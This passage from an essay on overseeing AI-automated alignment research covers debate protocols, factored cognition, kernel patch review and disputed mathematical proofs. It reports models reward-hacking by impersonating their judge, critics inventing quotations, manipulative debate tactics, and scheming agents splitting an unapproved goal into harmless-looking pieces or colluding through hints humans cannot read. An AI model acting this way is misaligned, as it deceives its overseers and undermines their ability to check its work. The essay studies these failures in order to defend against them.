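*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models with this protocol. Guan and Hou used models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to argue about long reading passages, and larger models to judge the final claims. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover barely changed during training. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn from training. But models that cannot divide a claim sensibly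 are a poor test of the theory, and the experiment included no deliberately hidden flaws.

### People who each see one piece

Before researchers had capable language models to test, the nonprofit Ought studied whether people could solve a problem together if each saw only a small part of it, an idea called factored cognition. By October 2019, more than 60 people were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week on its experiments. In some, judges could read only 650 characters.

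*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) describes a test that used short arguments for claims about movie reviews. Each participant judged one step without seeing the review or the other steps. The group could reject some bad arguments because someone noticed an implausible step. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, so the method was unreliable even for arguments of one to five steps. Wei Dai, a commenter, did not find the results very conclusive and asked whether Ought had continued the experiments.

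If people cannot agree on single steps in an argument about a movie review, they are unlikely to do better with a hundred steps about a language model. Some of the disagreement in the experiment may have come from missing context, since a step can look doubtful until the reader sees what it refers to. A kernel reviewer, by contrast, looks at one patch at a time but can open the rest of the program when needed.

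In another experiment from 2020, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, people worked on problems in short turns, each continuing where the last person stopped. One participant recalled a problem that clearly required a fast test for whether a number is prime. Someone could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the full problem. Work divides easily at a point like this because people can check the piece without knowing what it is for.

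### Debates with human and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

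Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. When groups of judges read the debate and voted, with more weight for confident members, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Even after debate, individual judges were only 7.6 percentage points more accurate than guessing. A team could not use judges like these to check each step of a chain, because if each verdict were right 57.6% of the time, five independent verdicts would all be right about 6% of the time.

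AI judges gave mixed results. Reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain the fall. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate should help when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the paper's own results are consistent with this.

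Style can also influence human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story after reading a debate between two AI systems. In some debates, one side used unnecessary jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an argument built around its opening facts. These tactics moved verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the study included only manipulated debates that had already changed at least one AI judge's verdict. But training a system to win debates would also favor tactics that work on its judge.

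In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge by writing comments as if it were the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a second copy of the model as critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

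The critics also learned to cheat. When Kenton and colleagues set no length limit, critics won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, whether or not the solution was wrong. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the judge was weaker still, critics invented quotations from the solution. Letting the first model reply to the critic made up for much of the judge's weakness.

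Kenton and colleagues also tried a rule close to the kernel's. In a setup without a critic, they told the model to present its solution in numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked lower than when the model wrote freely, then fell quickly. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The judge was still deciding whether the final answer was right, so the result does not rule out a benefit from checking each step. But it suggests that this format alone will not stop a model from fooling a weak judge.

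Mathematics is a favorable subject for debate because every problem has a definite answer. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* also started with checkable tasks, on the reasoning that if debate training fails there, it will almost certainly fail on fuzzy ones. Success on checkable tasks doesn't show that debate training will work on fuzzy ones. Kenton and colleagues expect that AI judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when no answer can be verified.

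### Which arguments can be checked locally

Checking an argument one step at a time is enough when a person or a machine can check every step. Checking only a few steps is enough when the conclusion would survive several errors, or when an opponent can reliably find the bad step and the judge can recognize it. A long, informal argument with a flaw that nobody can locate meets none of these conditions.

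The steps must also answer the right question. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined AI solutions to science problems that reached the correct answer without using the skill the problem was meant to test. For example, a model might find a number by repeated trial when the problem called for analysis. Every step in such a solution can be correct. Only about 42% of the solutions flagged by a program that looked for faulty steps were of this kind. A step-by-step check would likewise pass a study that measured politeness instead of honesty.

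Much of an alignment study can be checked one piece at a time. If an agent wrongly says it trained a model on certain data, a critic can point to the line of code that loads a different file, and a reviewer can confirm the error in a minute. The same is true of a mislabeled test question or a wrong sum.

The argument for an overall safety assessment is only partly of this kind. Its evidence is mostly correlated, not deductive, so the argument is usually not one long chain, and a large body of varied studies could be quite stable. But the conclusion may depend on one or two claims that no other evidence can replace, such as the claim that scheming leaves a trace in a model's internal signals. A good debate could save the judge a lot of reading by leading straight to such a claim. The judge would then have to decide whether it is true, which is a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

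A team could still use stability as a rule for submissions. The research agent would have to state, for each claim, whether the conclusion would survive if that claim were false, and reviewers could test a few of these statements. A reviewer with time for five claims out of a hundred should read those the conclusion depends on. If there are fifty of those, even 99% confidence in each gives only about a 61% chance that all of them are true, assuming errors are independent. The team could send the argument back and ask for a more robust one without having to show which step is false.

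## What is lost when a result only makes sense as a whole

A team that sends back every argument it cannot check in parts will send back some good work that loses its value when divided. Sometimes the parts are useless until all of them are in place. Sometimes a theory makes predictions only when combined with other assumptions, so no experiment can test it alone. And sometimes the work introduces a new concept that is valuable for the questions it leads people to ask.

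### Twenty years of real-time patches

A real-time system guarantees that it will respond within a fixed time. Leemhuis, in *After 20 years of painstaking work*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that, without that guarantee, might turn a little too late and knock over a shelf. Ordinary Linux was quick on average but could keep an urgent program waiting while it finished something unimportant. In October 2004 Ingo Molnar posted a set of patches that let the kernel interrupt almost any of its own work. The project became known as PREEMPT_RT, and its code entered the main kernel piece by piece. *Real-Time "PREEMPT_RT" Support Merged For Linux 6.12* (Larabel, 2024) reports that Torvalds merged the last essential part in September 2024.

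The guarantee depends on the whole kernel. One long delay in the wrong place breaks it, so a kernel with 95% of the patches does not give 95% of the guarantee. Still, most of the work arrived in self-contained pieces. Thomas Gleixner, who led the project for most of its life, and a colleague count about 10,000 merged patches in their history of it, *It is really time to celebrate!* (Gleixner and Egger, 2024). In the first five years these included more precise timers, tools for recording what the kernel is doing, and a checker that detects mistakes in how programs lock shared data. The real-time project needed all of these, but each was also useful for other purposes, so a maintainer with no interest in real-time work could approve it on its own merits.

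Torvalds had advised the developers to hide each "crazy feature" in a "Trojan Horse" gift that looked obviously good. In practice, they separated preparatory changes, which did not affect the kernel's behavior, from changes that altered it. To replace an old mechanism, they first built the new one on top of parts of it. They then converted the code that used the old mechanism step by step and removed the obsolete parts last, which kept the kernel working at every stage.

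A safety team should be wary of that advice, because a scheming agent could also submit a series of useful pieces that together serve a purpose nobody has approved. The real-time developers, by contrast, discussed their general approach at a kernel summit in Ottawa in 2005, so anyone reviewing a timer patch could find out what it was for. Most of the developers at the summit agreed to the approach, provided it did not disrupt existing work.

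Some pieces were useful only as part of the whole. The core of the real-time code went into version 5.15, according to Leemhuis, but nobody could switch it on in the main kernel until version 6.12, about three years later. Leaving new code unused like this goes against the kernel's guides. It probably did little harm, because people who added the remaining patches themselves were already running the code.

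The last obstacle was printk, the function that kernel code calls to print a message. It has to deliver an emergency message even while the machine is crashing, and without holding up an urgent program. Gleixner and Egger estimate that developers wrote more than 1,000 patches for it over six years. Corbet (2023) reports in *The real realtime preemption end game* that about 300 had been merged or were waiting to be merged by November 2023. A first version entered the kernel in the summer of 2022, but the developers withdrew it before the release because bugs soon appeared. Making a change divisible can also take a good deal of engineering. The developers had to redesign part of the work so that people could update 76 console drivers one at a time instead of all at once.

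The long wait was hard on the people who maintained the unmerged patches. Edge (2014) reports in *The future of the realtime patch set* that by October 2014 the funding had run out, and Gleixner announced that real-time Linux was now his hobby. About one and a half people were keeping it alive. Each new version took six months to develop and another six to stabilize. Other developers kept making the main kernel faster in ways that were "horrible for realtime", and nothing in the main kernel stopped them. Around two dozen companies wrote to ask when the next version would be ready, but none paid for it. New funding arrived in 2015.

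Users suffered less because they could get the whole patch set from outside the main kernel. In *The RT patch*, Rostedt described it in 2015 as the longest and largest patch set in wide use outside the kernel. So factories and studios were already using the whole patch set while its pieces went through review.

It is hard to say how much of the delay the splitting rule caused. Leemhuis blames the complexity of the work and the companies that used it without contributing. Developers would have had to solve the printk problem under any rule. Torvalds thought in 2010 that the main kernel had improved along the way. He suspected the real-time patches had too, because their developers had to satisfy people like him who did not care much about real-time.

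A long research project can often be divided in the same way. Work on detecting scheming from a model's internal signals might first produce a collection of models with planted objectives, and then a faster tool for recording the signals. Other researchers would want both even if the detector failed. A team should ask for such parts first. The claim that the detector works on real scheming will still come last, and these parts are not evidence for it.

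### Theories that no experiment tests alone

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a single hypothesis. To predict anything from a hypothesis, a physicist also needs background assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings. If the predicted observation fails to appear, the hypothesis or at least one assumption is false, but physicists can't tell which by logic alone. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general in 1951, and argued that people can keep any statement if they change enough of the others.

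Astronomers met the problem twice in the 19th century. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory, assumed an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, and some of them looked for another planet, but this time there wasn't one and the theory was wrong.

The argument seems to be a problem for any rule that requires each claim to be checkable on its own. We can't predict a test result from "This model is not scheming" unless we also assume that scheming would show up in what the test measures, that the model did not recognize the test, and that the scoring program works. A clean result is consistent with an honest model, but also with a scheming one if any of those assumptions is false.

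But scientists do find out which assumption is at fault. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that seemed to have travelled 730 kilometers in about 60 billionths of a second less than light would take. They suspected the statistical method they had used to estimate when the neutrinos left, so they repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses, which made the departure time clear. The neutrinos still arrived early. The team later found that a badly connected optical cable had distorted the timing, and another experiment in the same laboratory, using its own equipment, measured neutrinos travelling at the speed of light. The physicists didn't have to test all of physics at once, because they could change one assumption at a time and hold the others fixed.

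Changing one assumption at a time also takes far less work than trying every combination. Ten assumptions, each true or false, have 1,024 combinations but only ten single changes. This method can mislead if two faults offset each other. OPERA had a second fault, in a clock, that pushed the result in the opposite direction, though not by enough to hide the first.

Duhem's argument is therefore a reason to reword the rule, not to drop it. Since every claim depends on assumptions, a team can require the author to list them and say, for each, which study varied it while keeping the rest the same. A study might read the internal signals by a second method, for example, or hide the signs that a model is being tested. For some assumptions the author will have to write "nobody has varied this", which at least tells reviewers where the argument could fail. For instance, researchers can plant different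 objectives in a model, but they can't yet vary whether a planted objective resembles one that a model has acquired by itself.

### Proof and understanding

The rule works less well for work whose main product is a new way of thinking. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, and that counting theorems misses this. He wrote that the 1976 computer-assisted proof that four colors are enough for any map caused controversy because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that doubts about the theorem had little to do with it.

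Thurston learned this from his own career. In the 1970s he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. He thought this was partly because his papers relied on background that few readers shared, and because readers wanted understanding more than answers. When he later developed a new account of three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people how he thought about them, and that field grew.

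Each of Thurston's foliation theorems could have passed a strict review. But readers lacked the picture that had led him to the theorems, and no list of separately checked theorems contains that picture.

AI-written proofs have sharpened this disagreement. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts consistency and reliability first because science depends on them. He turned to computers because referees spent years on his proof about the densest way to pack spheres and could not certify it as a whole, according to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express. The same article reports that Terence Tao, in an October 2026 lecture, called problem-solving only a means to broader ends and said that optimizing it blindly any further would now harm mathematics.

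A certificate and an explanation of the same result can even fail to match. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, as both a paper and Lean code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the result holds is studying an argument that the checker has not verified.

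### The dispute over the abc conjecture

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician in Kyoto, released about 600 pages that he said proved the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with d, the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 16 = 21, those primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so d is 210, much larger than c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the only primes are 2 and 3, so d is 6 and c is larger. The conjecture says that for any ε above zero, c exceeds d^(1+ε) in only finitely many cases.

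Mochizuki's proof rests on inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT), which he built himself and few people could follow. Three months later, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that a proof has to convince other mathematicians, and that the person who claims one is responsible for convincing them. This is the kernel maintainers' position, applied to mathematics. Mochizuki has answered over the years that people must study the theory before they judge it.

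In 2018 the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him in Kyoto, and afterwards reported a gap at one step, the proof of a statement numbered Corollary 3.12. A much simplified version shows why it matters. Raising numbers to the power N preserves multiplication but not addition: (2 × 3)² equals 2² × 3², but (2 + 3)² is 25 while 2² + 3² is 13. It also multiplies the logarithm of a number by N. Mochizuki links two copies of a number system through such a map, so that they share their multiplication but not their addition. He then claims to compare a measure of size, h, across the two copies with only a small error C. That would give

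N × h ≤ h + C, and therefore h ≤ C / (N − 1).

Mochizuki needs a limit on h to prove the conjecture. Scholze and Stix argued that the two copies can be treated as one without losing anything, and that keeping track of the factor N then means allowing an error of about (N − 1) × h. With that error, the inequality would reduce to the statement that h is no larger than h. Mochizuki replied that they had misread the theory, because it works only if the copies stay distinct.

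The critics narrowed 600 pages to a single step, as a good opponent in a debate should, but this did not end the argument. To judge the step, a reader has to decide whether the copies may be merged, and Mochizuki's answer depends on the theory the step belongs to.

The papers were published anyway. The journal *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, whose editor in chief is Mochizuki, accepted them in April 2020 (Yirka, 2020, *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published*). Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, takes a third position. He finds a gap in Mochizuki's argument because a theorem it builds on does not supply enough of the distinct structures the theory needs. He offers a broader theory that he says does supply them and includes Mochizuki's as a special case. Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the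 Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, still treats the criticisms as misunderstandings.

According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, most experts regard the conjecture as open and the theory as flawed, and few will discuss it publicly. The article describes a deadlock that is partly social. Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician in Kyoto, is organizing an international research year for 2027 and 2028 so that people can work together on the wider field without first settling the dispute.

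Mochizuki has now begun to formalize his theory in Lean. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, describes a vicious circle in which people won't study the theory without some confidence that it is correct, which they can gain only by studying it. He hopes code will break the circle by recording the logic in a form that people cannot misread. His plan has five stages, and in April 2026 his group was early in the first, which covers the disputed step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. They had divided that step at an intermediate statement, "3.11.5", which does not appear in the original papers, and had written but not released bare code for the part after it.

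If Lean eventually accepts the whole proof, with the conjecture correctly stated, we will know the conjecture is true. The finished part shows at most that the corollary follows from 3.11.5. The difficulty may have moved into 3.11.5, so splitting the proof helps here only once someone has split and checked all of it. Mochizuki himself writes that the first stage, properly understood, shows that the real interest lies in the second, the proof of Theorem 3.11.

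Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge described the code for his Riemann proof as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof anyway, because experts had already vetted the statement and programs could check every step. Mathematicians still have to work out the reasoning behind it. Mochizuki, by contrast, offered hundreds of pages of explanation, but after 14 years most of his colleagues do not accept his proof. A reviewer could reasonably accept the Riemann proof but not Mochizuki's, even without understanding either.

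### What a strict rule would discourage in alignment research

New concepts matter in alignment research because they determine what people measure. Nobody could make a claim about the "performance gap recovered" until someone thought of using a weak model that teaches a strong one as a stand-in for human supervision. Once the measure existed, agents could work on raising it, and a server could score every attempt. But somebody had to judge whether the stand-in was a good one, because the original proposal had no such test.

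Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to invent research ideas and measures of this kind in a later stage of automation. They warn that a flaw in a measure would affect all the research that relies on it. They also expect the agents' safety assessments to rely increasingly on concepts that people find unfamiliar. A team could have to decide whether to release a model while experts dispute an AI system's argument that it is safe, much as mathematicians have disputed Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture.

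Carlsmith's plan would postpone this by automating empirical research before conceptual research. One reader of his essay objected that ordinary science already depends on conceptual work, and gave an example from neuroscience. The reader had found two figures for how long cells take to reabsorb a chemical messenger, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Someone who trusted only experiments would repeat both measurements and get the same two figures again. He thought the figures differed because one was actually the time the chemical takes to clear the gap between cells, an explanation that repeating the measurements would not have suggested.

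Carlsmith replied that he classifies research by how people can evaluate it, not by the kind of thinking that produces it. Once somebody proposes that the two figures measure different things, an experiment can test the idea. This is a fair answer for ideas that an agent submits, but the reader's rejoinder is harder to answer. People can usually check an agent's report that a study has a conceptual gap, but not a report that nothing is missing. A rule about submitted pieces has the same weakness, since reviewers can approve every claim in a study without learning that it addressed the wrong question.

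Another reader similarly complained that Bowkis and colleagues neglect how researchers formulate problems. Before 2008, banks priced bundles of loans using models whose correlations came from years when house prices had only risen. The mathematics was sound, so checking it more carefully would not have helped. Aircraft once flew into the ground while their autopilots worked exactly as specified, and specialists in human behavior from outside the engineering teams were needed to explain how pilots lost track of what the automation was doing. The complaint is a little unfair, because the paper lists steering a body of research among the important tasks that are hard to supervise, but it does so only in a footnote and says little more about it.

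A strict rule would discourage this kind of work by making it a poor use of an agent's time. Suppose a team accepts nine in ten studies that improve a known score, but only one in ten that cast doubt on whether the score measures the right thing. An agent trying to get its work accepted will succeed nine times as often with the first kind, so the second could disappear without anyone forbidding it. Larger theories would do even worse, because their early parts often show no benefit. A project that needs ten approvals in a row, each with an 80% chance, has about an 11% chance of finishing.

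However, most ambitious new theories are probably wrong, and studying them takes a lot of time. If number theorists had spent years on IUT from 2012 out of courtesy, they would have had less time for other work. The danger is greater for a safety team, because a persuasive but false theory of why a model is safe could lead to the model's release. The team needs some way to investigate a large idea before having any reason to believe it.

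### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a cover letter, called part zero of a series in the Linux kernel's guides, which explains what the patches achieve together. Git does not keep the letter with the patches, and according to the kernel documentation nothing in it reaches the permanent record, so each patch still needs a complete description. Losing the letter is tolerable for code because people can still examine the merged program. In research, the letter may be the only place where anyone argues that the pieces support the conclusion. A team should therefore keep it, treat that argument as a separate claim, and name someone to review it. A good letter would also list the assumptions and the studies that varied them.

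Authors can also show unfinished work early. The kernel's documentation recommends this for complex changes, along with a note of what remains to be done and any known problems. It says that fewer people will look at half-finished patches, but those who do can still help steer the work in a better direction. The real-time developers worked in public from the start. Mochizuki, by contrast, developed his theory over years and released it complete, so other mathematicians had no chance to learn its ideas gradually or to question early on the choice that later divided them. A research agent can produce early drafts with almost no effort, so a team would have to limit how many it reads.

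Large proposals probably need a separate review process. Reviewers would decide whether an idea deserves a month of work, which they can do without deciding whether it is true. The team might set aside a tenth of its reading time for such proposals. It could ask each author for a small worked case and, by a set date, one result that existing theories would not predict. Work that depended on the idea could continue separately, as the real-time patches did, while the team accepted only the parts that held up without it. Nobody could cite an idea as evidence that a model is safe if it had only been approved for further work.

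That route would still favor agents that write attractive proposals. The required result reduces this advantage, at least for theories that make predictions soon. A purely philosophical idea may not produce such a result, and the team would then have to rely on argument among people who have made the effort to understand it.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a remedy they call compactification. Given a thousand AI-written studies, an agent would write a few new ones designed to convey what the thousand had found. This would avoid having to trust an agent to pick the ten existing studies that matter most. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the old ones. More accurate predictions would earn a higher score, which developers could train agents to raise. People could then review a handful of studies properly, and would have fewer correlated results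 to combine. Bowkis and colleagues offer this as an idea for future research and have not tried it.

The second agent may be able to guess many conclusions without reading anything, so the team should score only the improvement. If it guesses 70% correctly beforehand and 85% afterwards, the new studies have supplied half of the 30% it was missing. Rare results are a bigger problem for the score. If 999 studies are reassuring and one is alarming, a compactification that leaves out the alarming one can still score 99.9%. The team could give unusual results more weight, or require the agent to include every result that disagrees with the rest.

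A high score also wouldn't show that the original studies were right. If they all relied on the assumption that scheming leaves a trace in a model's internal signals, an excellent compactification would reproduce that assumption. Reviewers might notice it more easily in five studies than in a thousand, provided the agent states it.

Who does the predicting also matters. Two agents built from the same model might understand each other through hints that mean nothing to a person, and the score would rise while the studies became harder for people to read. A team could guard against this by having its own members read some of the new studies and predict old results they have not seen. People who can do that have gained some of the understanding that Thurston wanted from a proof, and are better placed to ask what the thousand studies left out.
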